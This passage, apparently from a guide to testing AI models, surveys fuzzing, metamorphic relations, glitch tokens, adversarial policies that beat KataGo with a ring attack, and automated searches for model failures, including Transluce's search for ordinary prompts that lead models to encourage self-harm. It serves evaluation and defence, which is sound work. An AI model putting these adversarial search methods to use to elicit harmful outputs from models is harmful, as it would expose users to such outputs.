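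None of these checks can show that the list is complete, so the published grid should show its limits. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) calls its ten-row list a "bookkeeping device" for stating which questions its tests can currently answer. Where an ability can't be verified, the paper reports that instead of using another model as a judge. An evaluator can do the same by leaving empty cells in the table and giving the number of templates and writers behind each result. Readers can then see from an entry such as "Negation: 0% failures, two templates, one writer" that the pass is based on very little evidence.

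## Random, altered and exhaustive inputs, and how to judge the outputs

Someone has to think of every row in an ability grid. Fuzzing avoids this by using a program to produce many random or altered inputs and watching for failures. Software engineers have used it since the late 1980s and have found tens of thousands of security flaws with it. It is just as easy to produce inputs for a language model, but much harder to tell which outputs are wrong.

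### Crashing programs with random characters

One stormy night in the late 1980s, a computer scientist from the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line. Rain had affected the line, which kept adding stray characters to his commands, and some standard programs crashed when they received them. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, turned this accident into a test of 88 utilities, the small programs such as editors and calculators that come with the Unix operating system. They worked as follows:

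1. A program called fuzz writes a stream of up to 100,000 random characters.
2. A script feeds the stream to a utility. If the utility expects a person at a keyboard, a second tool imitates the keyboard and screen.
3. The script checks whether the utility crashed or hung, which means that it stopped responding or ran on endlessly. Any other ending counts as a success, even if the output is nonsense.
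4. The script saves the input behind each crash, so that anyone can repeat it.
5. A programmer works out which characters caused the failure and reads the source code to find the mistake.

Only the last step requires knowledge of the utility. Fuzz produces the same kind of characters for a text editor as for a calculator, and a crash is a failure in both, so the testers don't need to guess what might be wrong.

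Fuzz produced the string "!o%8f", which crashed a version of the C shell, a program that runs typed commands. In that shell, an exclamation mark repeats an earlier command, in this case one beginning with "o%8f". The shell found no such command, so it put the text into an error message and passed it to a printing function. That function treats "%8f" as an instruction to print a number, but the shell hadn't supplied one. To write this test on purpose, a tester would have needed to know about both the feature that repeats commands and the printing function.

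Miller repeated the work several times with different colleagues. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) reports the best-known repeat, from 2020.

| Tests | System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | DEC VAX | 85 | 25 | 29% |
| First study | Sun | 83 | 21 | 25% |
| First study | HP | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| First study | Citrus 386 (Xenix) | 55 | 16 | 29% |
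| First study | IBM AIX | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| First study | Sequent | 73 | 19 | 26% |
| 2020 | Linux | 74 | 9 | 12% |
| 2020 | macOS | 76 | 12 | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 78 | 15 | 19% |

IBM had tested AIX as a commercial product, but random characters made about a quarter of its utilities fail. Ordinary testing had evidently missed this kind of mistake. Many specialists were still unimpressed, and the first paper received hostile reviews.

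Some users had already run into bugs like these. When the researchers asked people in their department about bugs they had never reported, all but one respondent had seen some, and about two thirds of the bugs were serious. They said it was quicker to try something else than to find the cause and report it, or that they expected nobody to look at a report.

### What was still there thirty years later

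Failure rates in 2020 were lower than in the first study but higher than in some of the studies in between. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found that every system it could compare had become noticeably more reliable. On Linux, 9% of utilities failed in 1995 and 12% in 2020. On macOS, the rate rose from 7% in 2006 to 16% in 2020.

Part of this rise comes from harder tests. The earlier studies used inputs of up to 100,000 characters, while the 2020 study used up to 100 million. Nine utilities failed only on inputs above the old limit, and three of these were among the nine failures on Linux. Without those three, the Linux failure rate would have been 8%, about the same as in 1995.

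In a separate test on the same release of Linux, the original tools made only 2% of 81 utilities fail (Trail of Bits, *Fuzzing Like It's 1989*, 2018). Input size can explain only some of the difference from 12%. The 2020 team also chose different utilities and switched their options on and off at random, which probably made more of the code run. A fuzzing result is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also gives the size and variety of the inputs.

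The most common mistake in the first study, reading data into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits, was still common in 2020. Programmers also still forgot to check whether a step had succeeded before using its result. Other mistakes had disappeared, including mishandling the end of a file and dividing by zero.

Four of the utilities contained bugs from 1994. One of them, checknr, looks for opening marks in a document that have no matching closing mark. It stores open marks in a list with room for 100 but never checks whether the list is full. On FreeBSD it crashed only after 4.8 million random characters, so the earlier tests could not have found the bug. In the simplest failure, a widely used programming tool called bison hung while trying to print an error message about a file that contained a single character, a carriage return. It had done so since 2012.

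### Simple bugs in heavily tested software

More fuzzing does not always help. Ormandy (2021), a member of Google's Project Zero security team, described a flaw in NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library. NSS was designed for digital signatures of at most 16,384 bits. If it received a longer one, it copied the whole signature into a space that was too small, overwriting adjacent memory.

Mozilla had fuzzed NSS extensively but missed the bug, even though an oversized input is one of the first things a tester might try. Ormandy attributes this partly to the testers fuzzing each part of the library separately. The fuzzers that ran the faulty code could not produce a signature that would trigger the bug. The coverage report combined all the fuzzers' results, so the faulty code appeared well tested.

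Random inputs also rarely reach code that runs only after something else has gone wrong. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many computers. In 48 of them, all or most users lost access or data. The systems' programmers had designed them to survive the loss of a machine and had tested them with tools that cause errors at random.

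In 92% of the 48 severe cases, the software had noticed a minor error and then handled it wrongly. Many of the mistakes were elementary:

| Mistake in the code that handles the error | Share of the 48 severe failures |
|---|---|
| It did nothing, or only wrote a line in a log | 25% |
| It shut everything down in response to a minor error | 8% |
| It contained a note such as "TODO" where the code should have been | 2% |
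| It was wrong in a way that any test running it would have shown | 23% |
| It failed only in circumstances that were hard to foresee | 34% |

The first four rows add up to 58%. In one of these cases, a "TODO" brought down a production cluster of 4,000 machines.

The random error tools missed these mistakes because they were unlikely to reach the faulty code by chance. One faulty block ran only if a particular series of events put the system into a rare state and an error then occurred at the right moment. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the code instead. A tester lists the blocks that handle errors, then looks for a way to run each one. One of the five systems had 2,652 such blocks in its main language, which is few enough to check them all.

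They also wrote a program, Aspirator, that checks code for the three most elementary mistakes. It took under 15 seconds per system and would have caught a third of the severe failures in the four systems it could analyze. Across nine systems, it found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable practices, with 115 false alarms. Most of these systems already used automatic checkers with hundreds of rules.

### No crash to watch for

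If an evaluator sends random characters to a chatbot, it might ask what the user meant or guess that the characters are a password. The evaluator learns very little from this, because the chatbot won't crash and random characters have no correct reply. With sensible questions, the difficulty is that a wrong answer is usually as fluent as a right one.

Software testers call this the oracle problem, and it affects ordinary software too. If a calculator returns 5 for 2 + 2 without crashing, a test that looks only for crashes will miss the error. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,068 test programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes publicly available software. Of these programs, 63.9% relied on crashes alone, and only 18.9% checked whether the software had done its job correctly.

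An evaluator of language models has several other oracles to choose from. Each one misses some wrong outputs and rejects some right ones.

| Oracle | What it requires | Wrong outputs it misses | Right outputs it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Nothing | Any wrong answer in normal text | Almost none |
| Answer key | A correct answer for every input | Those that match a mistake in the key | Those in an unexpected form, or where the key is wrong |
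| Metamorphic relation | A rule that right answers must obey | Those that obey the rule anyway | Those where altering the input also altered the right answer |
| Disagreement between models | Two or more models | Those on which the models agree | Those of whichever model was right, until someone checks |
| Model as judge | A judge that is reliable on the task | Those the judge would also have given | Those the judge misunderstands |

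The most direct way to judge outputs is to compare them with an answer key, and evaluators should do this when a program can compute the key. For example, a program can count the letters in a million words without a mistake. For most questions, somebody has to write the key by hand, which limits how many inputs an evaluator can test.

### Comparing two models

In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to several programs that should produce the same output and looks for differences. Compiler engineers were among the first to use it, because two compilers should turn the same source code into programs that behave alike. An evaluator can do the same with several language models on any question with a single right answer.

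Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 20 questions, and on 10 of those they give the same wrong answer. They disagree on 70 questions: 30 where only the first model is wrong, 30 where only the second is, and 10 where both are wrong in different ways. A person who checks those 70 instead of all 1,000 will find 40 of the first model's 50 failures.

In the ten that remain hidden, both models make the same mistake. Failures that many models share are therefore the hardest to find this way. In early 2024, an evaluator who asked several chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry" would often have found that they agreed on two. The three models that Elorian asked about the bookshelf also gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies learn from similar text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. It helps to compare systems that work differently,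 such as a language model and a conventional program, or the same model with and without reasoning.

### Asking a model to judge

A judge model can assess answers that have no single correct text, such as a summary or a piece of advice. How well this works depends on the task. Comparing an answer with a reliable key is fairly easy, and the model that graded Humanity's First Exam seems to have made few mistakes.

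Without an answer key, a model acting as judge has to work out the answer itself. If it can't count overlapping ropes in a picture, it can't tell whether another model has counted them correctly. This matters especially for simple failures, because an evaluator is likely to trust a strong model on an easy question. Before relying on a judge, the evaluator can test it on 50 right and 50 wrong answers to the same kind of question and count how many it classifies correctly.

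### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic relations, like those behind CheckList's invariance and directional tests, let an evaluator detect a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Qian and colleagues give a formal definition, which applies to language models as follows. Let *f*(*x*) be the correct output for an input *x*, and *p*(*x*) the output that the model actually gives. A metamorphic relation is a condition

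*R*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*, *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*xₙ*))

that must hold for every suitable set of inputs. To test a model with it, an evaluator:

1. replaces *f* with *p*, so that the condition is about the model's outputs;
2. runs the model on one or more source inputs;
3. alters the source inputs as the relation prescribes, and runs the model on these follow-up inputs;
4. checks whether the condition holds.

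If every output were correct, *p* would equal *f* on these inputs and the condition would hold. A violation therefore proves that at least one output is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

Vendrow and colleagues found that models asked which of two events came second often named the first. To test for this failure, an evaluator could use the source input "Maria fed the cat and then watered the plants. Which did she do first?" and replace "first" with "second" in the follow-up input. The right answers must differ, whatever they are, so the relation is *f*(*x*₁) ≠ *f*(*x*₂). A model that answers "fed the cat" both times violates this relation. The evaluator could run this test on 10,000 such sentences from novels without labelling any of them.

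Another relation is that replacing "Maria" with "Ivan" must not change the answer. If both versions ask what happened second, a model with this failure will answer "fed the cat" to each, so it passes the test despite being wrong both times. Relations that require the answer to stay the same can detect only inconsistent errors, and a model that answered "unknown" to everything would pass them all. The best models' remaining errors are often consistent, as GPT-6.2 Astra's were on Humanity's First Exam, so relations that require the answer to change in a particular way are more useful for finding them.

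The reversal curse also violates a metamorphic relation. If a model names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, it should include him when asked to list her children. An evaluator who checked this relation on a few hundred facts about famous people in 2020 would probably have found the problem three years earlier, but they would have had to think of the relation first. Fuzzing an ordinary program requires no idea of what might go wrong, because a crash is always a failure. For a language model, a program can still generate the inputs, but a person usually has to come up with the rule for judging the outputs.

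### LLMorph's half a million tests

The largest test of this kind on language models used a tool called LLMorph. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (*LLMORPH*, 2026) collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from 44 papers and built 36 of them into the tool. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and identifying how the people and things in a text are related.

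In one example, the passage was "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", and the question was what geological features glaciers form. The prompt's instructions were to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it did not contain the answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown". When LLMorph added random spaces to the text, the answer changed to "cirque".

Cho and colleagues treat "unknown" as the correct answer because a cirque forms glaciers and not the reverse. But glaciers also carve out cirques, so someone who ignored the instruction about the passage could defend the second answer. An evaluator with an answer key would have to decide which answer is correct before scoring the question. The metamorphic test shows that something is wrong without requiring that decision, since extra spaces cannot change what the passage says.

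The researchers tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In 561,267 test runs, the outputs broke the relation 18% of the time on average. Testing with labelled answers had missed some of these failures.

A model can break a relation without making a mistake. The researchers read 937 violations and found that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. If an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and gets 180 violations, all 180 are real mistakes if there are no false alarms, but only 54 are if the false alarm share is 70%. An average failure rate across many relations is therefore a poor measure of how often a model is wrong.

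LLMorph's design suggests where some of the false alarms come from. It makes simple changes, such as adding a random sentence, with ordinary code, but it paraphrases with a language model, by default the model under test. A poor paraphrase can change the right answer. To compare two texts, LLMorph uses a small model to score how similar they are in meaning, and by default it treats them as equivalent if they score 0.8 or above. Two correct answers worded very differently can score below that.

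Violations can also occur by chance, so an evaluator should run each original prompt twice. If 6% of answers change when the prompt is unchanged, a 7% violation rate for a relation is almost no evidence that the alteration affected the answers.

All three models are several generations old, so the 18% does not apply to models from late 2026. The range of false alarms will probably stay relevant longer because it depends largely on how well the relations fit the tasks.

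### Many failing questions but no new family

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (October 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues tested two openly available models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, on rewritten multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They applied six published kinds of rewrite to each question, all meant to leave the answer unchanged, such as adding irrelevant information or turning a sentence into the form "What she found was…". Qwen failed on 8.1% of the rewrites of questions it had answered correctly in their original form, and Gemma failed on 7.2%.

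In an AI-assisted check of 600 of the rewrites, which Hu and colleagues treat as preliminary, only 261 clearly kept the task the same, and three of the six kinds of rewrite failed entirely. The doubtful rewrites do not account for the failures, though, because Qwen failed on 8.6% of the accepted rewrites and 7.4% of the rejected ones. On a different set of reading questions, with rewrites that a model had screened for changes in meaning, Qwen failed on only 2.5% and Gemma on 2.1%.

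The two models also tended to be vulnerable on the same questions. Across the 378 questions that both answered correctly in the original wording, the rank correlation between their vulnerabilities was 0.44. This is further evidence that different models share weak points, and a reason not to rely only on disagreement between models to find failures.

The researchers then searched for rewrites outside the six kinds. They started with 241 new questions that Qwen had answered correctly, and had a language model write natural-sounding rewrites of each. An automatic filter removed rewrites that seemed to change the meaning. A formula estimated how likely each remaining rewrite was to make Qwen fail. The estimate was based on how strongly Qwen had favoured the right answer to the original question, how far the rewrite shifted Qwen's internal activity, and how much its later layers amplified that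 shift. The search kept the four most promising rewrites of each question, generated variations on them, and repeated this twice more. The search scored 25,691 rewrites in all, and nobody looked at Qwen's answers to the rewrites until it had finished.

| Group of rewrites | Number | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk rewrites, kept for comparison | 482 | 12 | 2.5% |
| Chosen at the start | 964 | 121 | 12.6% |
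| Chosen after one round | 964 | 151 | 15.7% |
| Chosen after two rounds | 964 | 174 | 18.0% |
| Chosen after three rounds | 964 | 193 | 20.0% |

The final group failed eight times as often as the comparison group. This ratio overstates the value of the search, since the researchers picked the comparison group for being unlikely to fail. Random rewrites would have been a fairer comparison. The three rounds raised the failure rate from 12.6% to 20.0%.

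The search found many failure cases but no new failure mode. Hu and colleagues sorted the rewrites into 12 groups by the kind of change, but none gave a rule that worked across questions. Even the strongest group was only about 1.08 times as common as expected. They suggest that the failures may not follow any particular way of phrasing a question, or that the program's rewrites may not have been varied enough to reveal a pattern.

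Another of their experiments favours the first explanation. They tested Qwen on 702 rewrites of new reading questions, each with the answer options in four orders. Qwen failed on 32 of the rewrites in at least one order, but 28 of those failed in only one order and none failed in all four. Each failure therefore depended on both the exact wording and the order of the options. An evaluator who finds a failure like this should try a few small changes to the question before describing it as a weakness. If the failure disappears when option B becomes option C, the model is probably close to undecided on that question, and there may be no missing skill to report.

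Both models are moderate in size and answered without reasoning first. Failures this fragile may be rarer in stronger models that reason before answering.

### Checking every token

Glitch tokens show what an evaluator can do when the list of possible inputs is short. GPT-3's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins noticed some strange entries, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", while grouping tokens by how similarly the model represented them. When they asked GPT-3 to repeat this string, it answered "distribute". It evaded the request, insulted the user or gave an unrelated word when asked to repeat some of the others.

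The likely cause is a mismatch between two collections of text. Developers build the vocabulary from character sequences that are common in one collection, then train the model on another. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was the name of a Reddit user who posted very often in a forum where people count upwards together. The name was common enough in the first collection to get its own token, but developers had probably left most of that forum out of the second, so the token almost never appeared in training.

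Fuzzing with random characters would not have found this, because the chance of typing the name's 17 letters in order is negligible. Random tokens would have worked much better, since each draw has a 1 in 50,257 chance of picking any given token. Miller and colleagues found something similar in 1995 when they tested programs that draw windows on a screen. Purely random data hardly got past the code that checks messages, but random messages in a valid format reached deeper and exposed more bugs.

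Sander Land and Max Bartolo turned the discovery into a systematic check in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They first tested whether ordinary text could ever produce each token, then used the model's weights to estimate how much training had changed each one. Finally, they asked the model to repeat the 2% of tokens that seemed to have changed least, and confirmed as undertrained those it was almost incapable of producing. They found such tokens in models from many developers. The second step covers the whole vocabulary, so evaluators don't have to guess which strings look odd.

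That step requires access to the weights. An evaluator without that access can still ask a model to repeat every token that corresponds to ordinary text. The outputs are easy to check, because the right answer is the input. If each prompt and answer together use about 50 tokens, testing a vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 2.5 million tokens, which is a small job.

### When it is possible to test everything

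A set of inputs is small enough to test completely if an evaluator can list every input, has the time and money to run them all, and can judge the outputs automatically. The number of tests is the number of inputs times the number of prompt wordings times the number of runs. The table shows how long some sets would take with one wording and one run, at 1,000 answers a minute.

| Set of inputs | Size | Time | Oracle |
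|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | 10,000 | 10 minutes | Calculator |
| Every token in GPT-3's vocabulary | 50,257 | 50 minutes | The output must match the input |
| Ordered pairs of different dates in one year, asking which is earlier | 132,860 | 2 hours | Calendar |
| Ordered pairs of tokens from GPT-3's vocabulary | 2.5 billion | 5 years | The output must match the input |
| Ten-word strings from a list of 5,000 words | About 10³⁷ | Not possible | None |

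Many simple tasks have few enough possible inputs to test them all. An evaluator of the invoice model from earlier could test every pair of dates in a morning, without guessing which dates might cause trouble. A complete test still covers only the wording and settings that the evaluator used. A model that compares two dates correctly in a short question may get them wrong at the end of a 40-page contract.

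Exhaustive sets become too large mainly because each added feature multiplies the number of combinations. Suppose invoices vary in six ways, such as currency, language and date format, with ten options for each. There are then a million kinds of invoice. But if a failure needs only a particular pair of options, such as Japanese text with American dates, the evaluator only has to cover every pair. There are 1,500 pairs and each invoice contains 15 of them, so fewer than 200 well-chosen invoices are enough.

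Testing pairs of conditions is enough only if failures need no more than two. In the systems that Yuan and colleagues studied, 23% of failures needed one event and another 50% needed two, so tests of single events and pairs could in principle have triggered about three quarters of them. The order of events mattered in most cases, and so did details such as which block of data a user wrote to. Nobody seems to have counted this for language models. An evaluator could start by taking known failures and removing one feature of the prompt at a time until the model gets the answer right.

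## Using another model to search

A model searching for failures tries an input, checks whether the system under test failed, and uses the result to choose the next input, unlike a fuzzer that picks inputs at random. This can uncover failures that occur only after a long series of unlikely steps, as researchers showed with the board game Go.

### Training an opponent for one Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, which is free, was the strongest publicly available Go program when the researchers tested it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then looks ahead through possible continuations. Each position it examines is called a visit. At 4,096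 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn from its losses.
2. They gave the adversary a network with random weights, so it started with no knowledge of the game.
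3. The adversary played the frozen copy over and over and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. They began with an early, weaker version of KataGo. Once the adversary was winning often enough, they moved on to a later version or let KataGo look further ahead.

The researchers did not tell the adversary what kind of mistake to look for. The rules of Go determine who has won, so they also had a reliable way to judge whether an attack had worked, without having to build one.

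The first weakness the adversary found was a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go. It got KataGo to pass too early, when a few stray enemy stones still cost KataGo most of its territory, and then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing no longer affected the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then repeated the search on the patched program and found a much more serious weakness.

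The new adversary places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into building a ring around it. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would notice the danger and could easily avoid it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's setting | Games | Won by the adversary |
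|---|---|---|
| Patched, no look-ahead | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits per move | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched, 4,096 visits per move | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched, 10 million visits per move | 50 | 72% |

Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Looking further ahead corrects some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it avoided the mistake in eight. They then took five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five when allowed a billion visits.

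The adversary plays Go so badly that an evaluator who picked opponents for their strength would not have chosen it. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked at about the level of a beginner over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the plan by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot run by someone else. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. This shows that the search had found a general failure mode. A weakness that depended on an exact sequence of moves, like the fragile question rewrites in the previous section, would not have helped him in new games.

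### Why self-play missed the ring

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later repairs, that ring-shaped groups are rare in the games KataGo played against itself to learn Go. The network therefore had too few examples to learn from, and what it had learned about ordinary groups did not carry over to ring-shaped ones.

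Self-play also does little to steer a program toward such positions. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, it also predicts no gain from attacking the ring. The program can play for years without exposing the mistake.

Random play would not have helped much either. Wang and colleagues tried several simple strategies against the patched KataGo, including playing random legal moves, playing along the edge and mirroring KataGo's moves, but none worked well. Pelrine's published wins lasted around 200 moves, and many of those moves had to serve the same plan, so a random player has almost no chance of carrying it out.

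### Repairs that stop the last attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new network even at 4,096 visits.

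Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and two repaired programs of their own.

| Repair | New attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with more training on rings | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Same network | "Gift" of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
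| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small centre | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Same network | Long ring, by a separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | Crowded ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. According to Wu, this happens because the rule changes the best move in fewer than one position in a thousand, and the same shape is usually harmless. The network seems to have learned to ignore the rule.

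The most thorough repair took nine rounds. In each, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final network beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but lost to a new one trained with less than 5% as much computing. The repair still made KataGo harder to beat, since the new adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

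The program built on a vision transformer had the same weakness, so the weakness does not come from the type of network that Go programs normally use. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a mixed design that lost to a ring adversary significantly less often, though Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable in some ring positions. They now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. Wu adds that rings differ in size, in what is inside them and in how many free points surround them. An adversary that wins with one kind of ring is unlikely to try others, so each repair tends to fix only a small part of the problem.

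The May 2024 network is the latest with a published attack, and the evidence since then is anecdotal. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones. The method he described, as reported in 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), resembles the ring attack, but he did not say which versions he meant. A month earlier the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he won the deciding game in a different way, by avoiding fights and protecting his territory.

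### Searching for wrong answers

A language model's answers can't be scored by the rules of a game, so a search needs another way to tell whether the model failed. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restricts its search to questions with a checkable answer. A language model writes each question and works out the answer using the web and a Python interpreter. ProbeLLM then puts the question to the target, the model under test, and records whether it failed.

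ProbeLLM starts from existing benchmark questions and searches in two ways. Its broad search looks for new weaknesses by sorting past questions into clusters, showing the question writer a typical one from each, and asking for a question on a different topic. Its local search gathers evidence about known weaknesses by making small changes to one question, such as replacing a name or a quantity, to see whether the failure recurs.

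Each new question branches off an earlier one, which forms a tree. To decide where to add the next question, ProbeLLM starts at the top and moves down to the branch with the highest score. For a branch *v* below a question *u*, the score is

*E*(*v*)/*N*(*v*) + β√(log *N*(*u*)/*N*(*v*))

*N* is the number of questions that have grown from that point, and *E*(*v*) is how many of the questions from *v* the target got wrong. (The program replaces an *N* of zero with 1.) The first term favours branches that have produced many failures, and the second, weighted by β, favours branches the search has hardly tried.

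Suppose β is 1 and a question has led to 20 others. Branch A produced ten of them, and the target failed on five. Branch B produced two, and the target answered both correctly. A scores 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 and B scores 0 + 1.22 = 1.22, so the next question comes from B. If the target answers it correctly too, B drops to 1.01 and the search returns to A. A branch with no failures is tried a few more times but doesn't use up the budget.

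A long list of failures may still contain only one failure mode. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the ideal search as one that maximises

min(*n*₁, *m*) + min(*n*₂, *m*) + … + min(*n*ₖ, *m*)

where *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the numbers of failures in each of *k* failure modes, and *m* is the most that count for any one of them. If *m* is 10, then 200 cases of a single failure mode score 10, while five cases of each of ten failure modes score 50. ProbeLLM cannot maximise this directly, because it doesn't know the failure modes in advance, but the formula guided its design.

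After the search, a language model writes a short description of each error, and ProbeLLM groups the failures by both question and description. Grouping by question alone would mostly produce topics, such as "football" and "invoices", and could separate failures that share the same mistake about dates. For each group, a model then reads a few typical failures, a few unusual ones, and the most similar questions that the target answered correctly. The correct answers help the model identify the limits of the failure. For example, a group might look like "miscounts people" until a similar question that the target answered correctly shows that it miscounts only when two people share a name.

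On questions developed from the MMLU benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% and Llama 3.1 8B failed 86%. The search moves towards questions that each model gets wrong, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in general. Each model also received different questions, which makes the figures a poor way to compare models.

Mistakes in the generated answer key could be a serious problem. Suppose a target is wrong on 10% of 1,000 new questions and the key is wrong on 5%. The target will get about 95 of the 950 questions with correct keys wrong. On the other 50, it will give about 45 right answers that the program marks as wrong, so nearly a third of the apparent failures are false. The search makes this worse because it asks more questions on topics with many apparent failures, even when faulty keys caused them. Web access and Python reduce such mistakes, but someone still has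 to check a sample from each group.

Many MMLU questions require specialist knowledge, so a search that starts from them will find few simple failures. ProbeLLM also accepts a user's own starting questions. An evaluator looking for simple failures can start the search with questions a person can answer in under a minute, and give more of the budget to local search.

### Rewarding a model for finding mistakes

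*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose question-writing model, unlike ProbeLLM's, learns during the search. This model, the questioner, writes several questions about a photograph, the target answers them, and a larger model, the verifier, judges both the questions and the answers. Only the questioner learns, through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely.

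Leaving out some details of scale, the reward for a question is

*a*(*s* + *f*)*V*(1 − *C*) − *b*(1 − *V*)

*V* is 1 if the question is valid, meaning that it is grammatical, asks one thing, depends on the picture and has a clear answer. *C* is 1 if the target answers correctly. Each is otherwise 0. A valid question receives a reward only if the target answers incorrectly, and an invalid question receives a penalty of *b*.

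The other two terms stop the questioner from repeating questions. The value of *s* falls as the question gets closer in meaning to one the target has already missed on that photograph. The value of *f* is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of recorded questions that began with the same words. The first "How many" question has an *f* of 1, and the tenth has 0.1.

The researchers used 1,000 everyday photographs and compared the trained questioner with several simpler methods. Its questions required 126 distinct skills, including 11 that no other method reached. The best of the other methods was the same questioner without training, whose questions required 109 skills, so most of the variety came from simply asking a model for questions. These figures count the skills that the questions required, not failures. The untrained questioner was also fairly good at finding errors, since the target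 got 32% of its valid questions wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, scored the final questions and answers. People agreed with 80% of its judgements about whether a question was valid, but only 75% of those about whether the target had failed, so a particular failure found this way needs checking by hand before it is reported. The targets were also small, with three to eight billion weights, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often the best current models fail.

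The questions became more complex as training went on, moving from prominent objects to fine details and combining more skills. This helps find new failures, but an evaluator looking for simple ones has to be careful. The reward is no higher for a very easy question than for a difficult one, and it falls for questions similar to those that have already exposed failures. Once the questioner has found the obvious failures, the reward can push it toward harder questions.

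An evaluator can save the questions from every stage of training, since the early ones may be the most useful. The evaluator can also limit each question to one or two skills and have a few people try a sample from each stage. When people start to need more than a minute, or to disagree about the answer, the search is no longer finding simple failures.

### Naming the behaviour first

Some searches start from a description of the behaviour to look for, such as "encourages the user to harm themselves". Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains models to write realistic prompts that make a target model behave as described. The lab reports in its own summary, reproduced in 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, that these models found ordinary-seeming prompts that led a target to encourage self-harm. The targets were openly available models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.

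Rare behaviour is hard to search for because there are almost no successes to learn from. If a target misbehaves in one answer out of 100,000, a search that tries 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of finding an example. To address this, Transluce uses the propensity bound, an estimated lower limit on how often and how strongly a target's answers fit the description. The search looks for prompts that raise this bound. A high value is evidence of a problem, but because the bound is a lower limit, a low value doesn't show that the target is safe.

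Other searches of this type look for categories of prompt. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) start from a written description of how a model should behave and search for kinds of user request that lead the model to depart from it. A category is more useful to a developer than one strange prompt, because real users are more likely to send a prompt that fits it.

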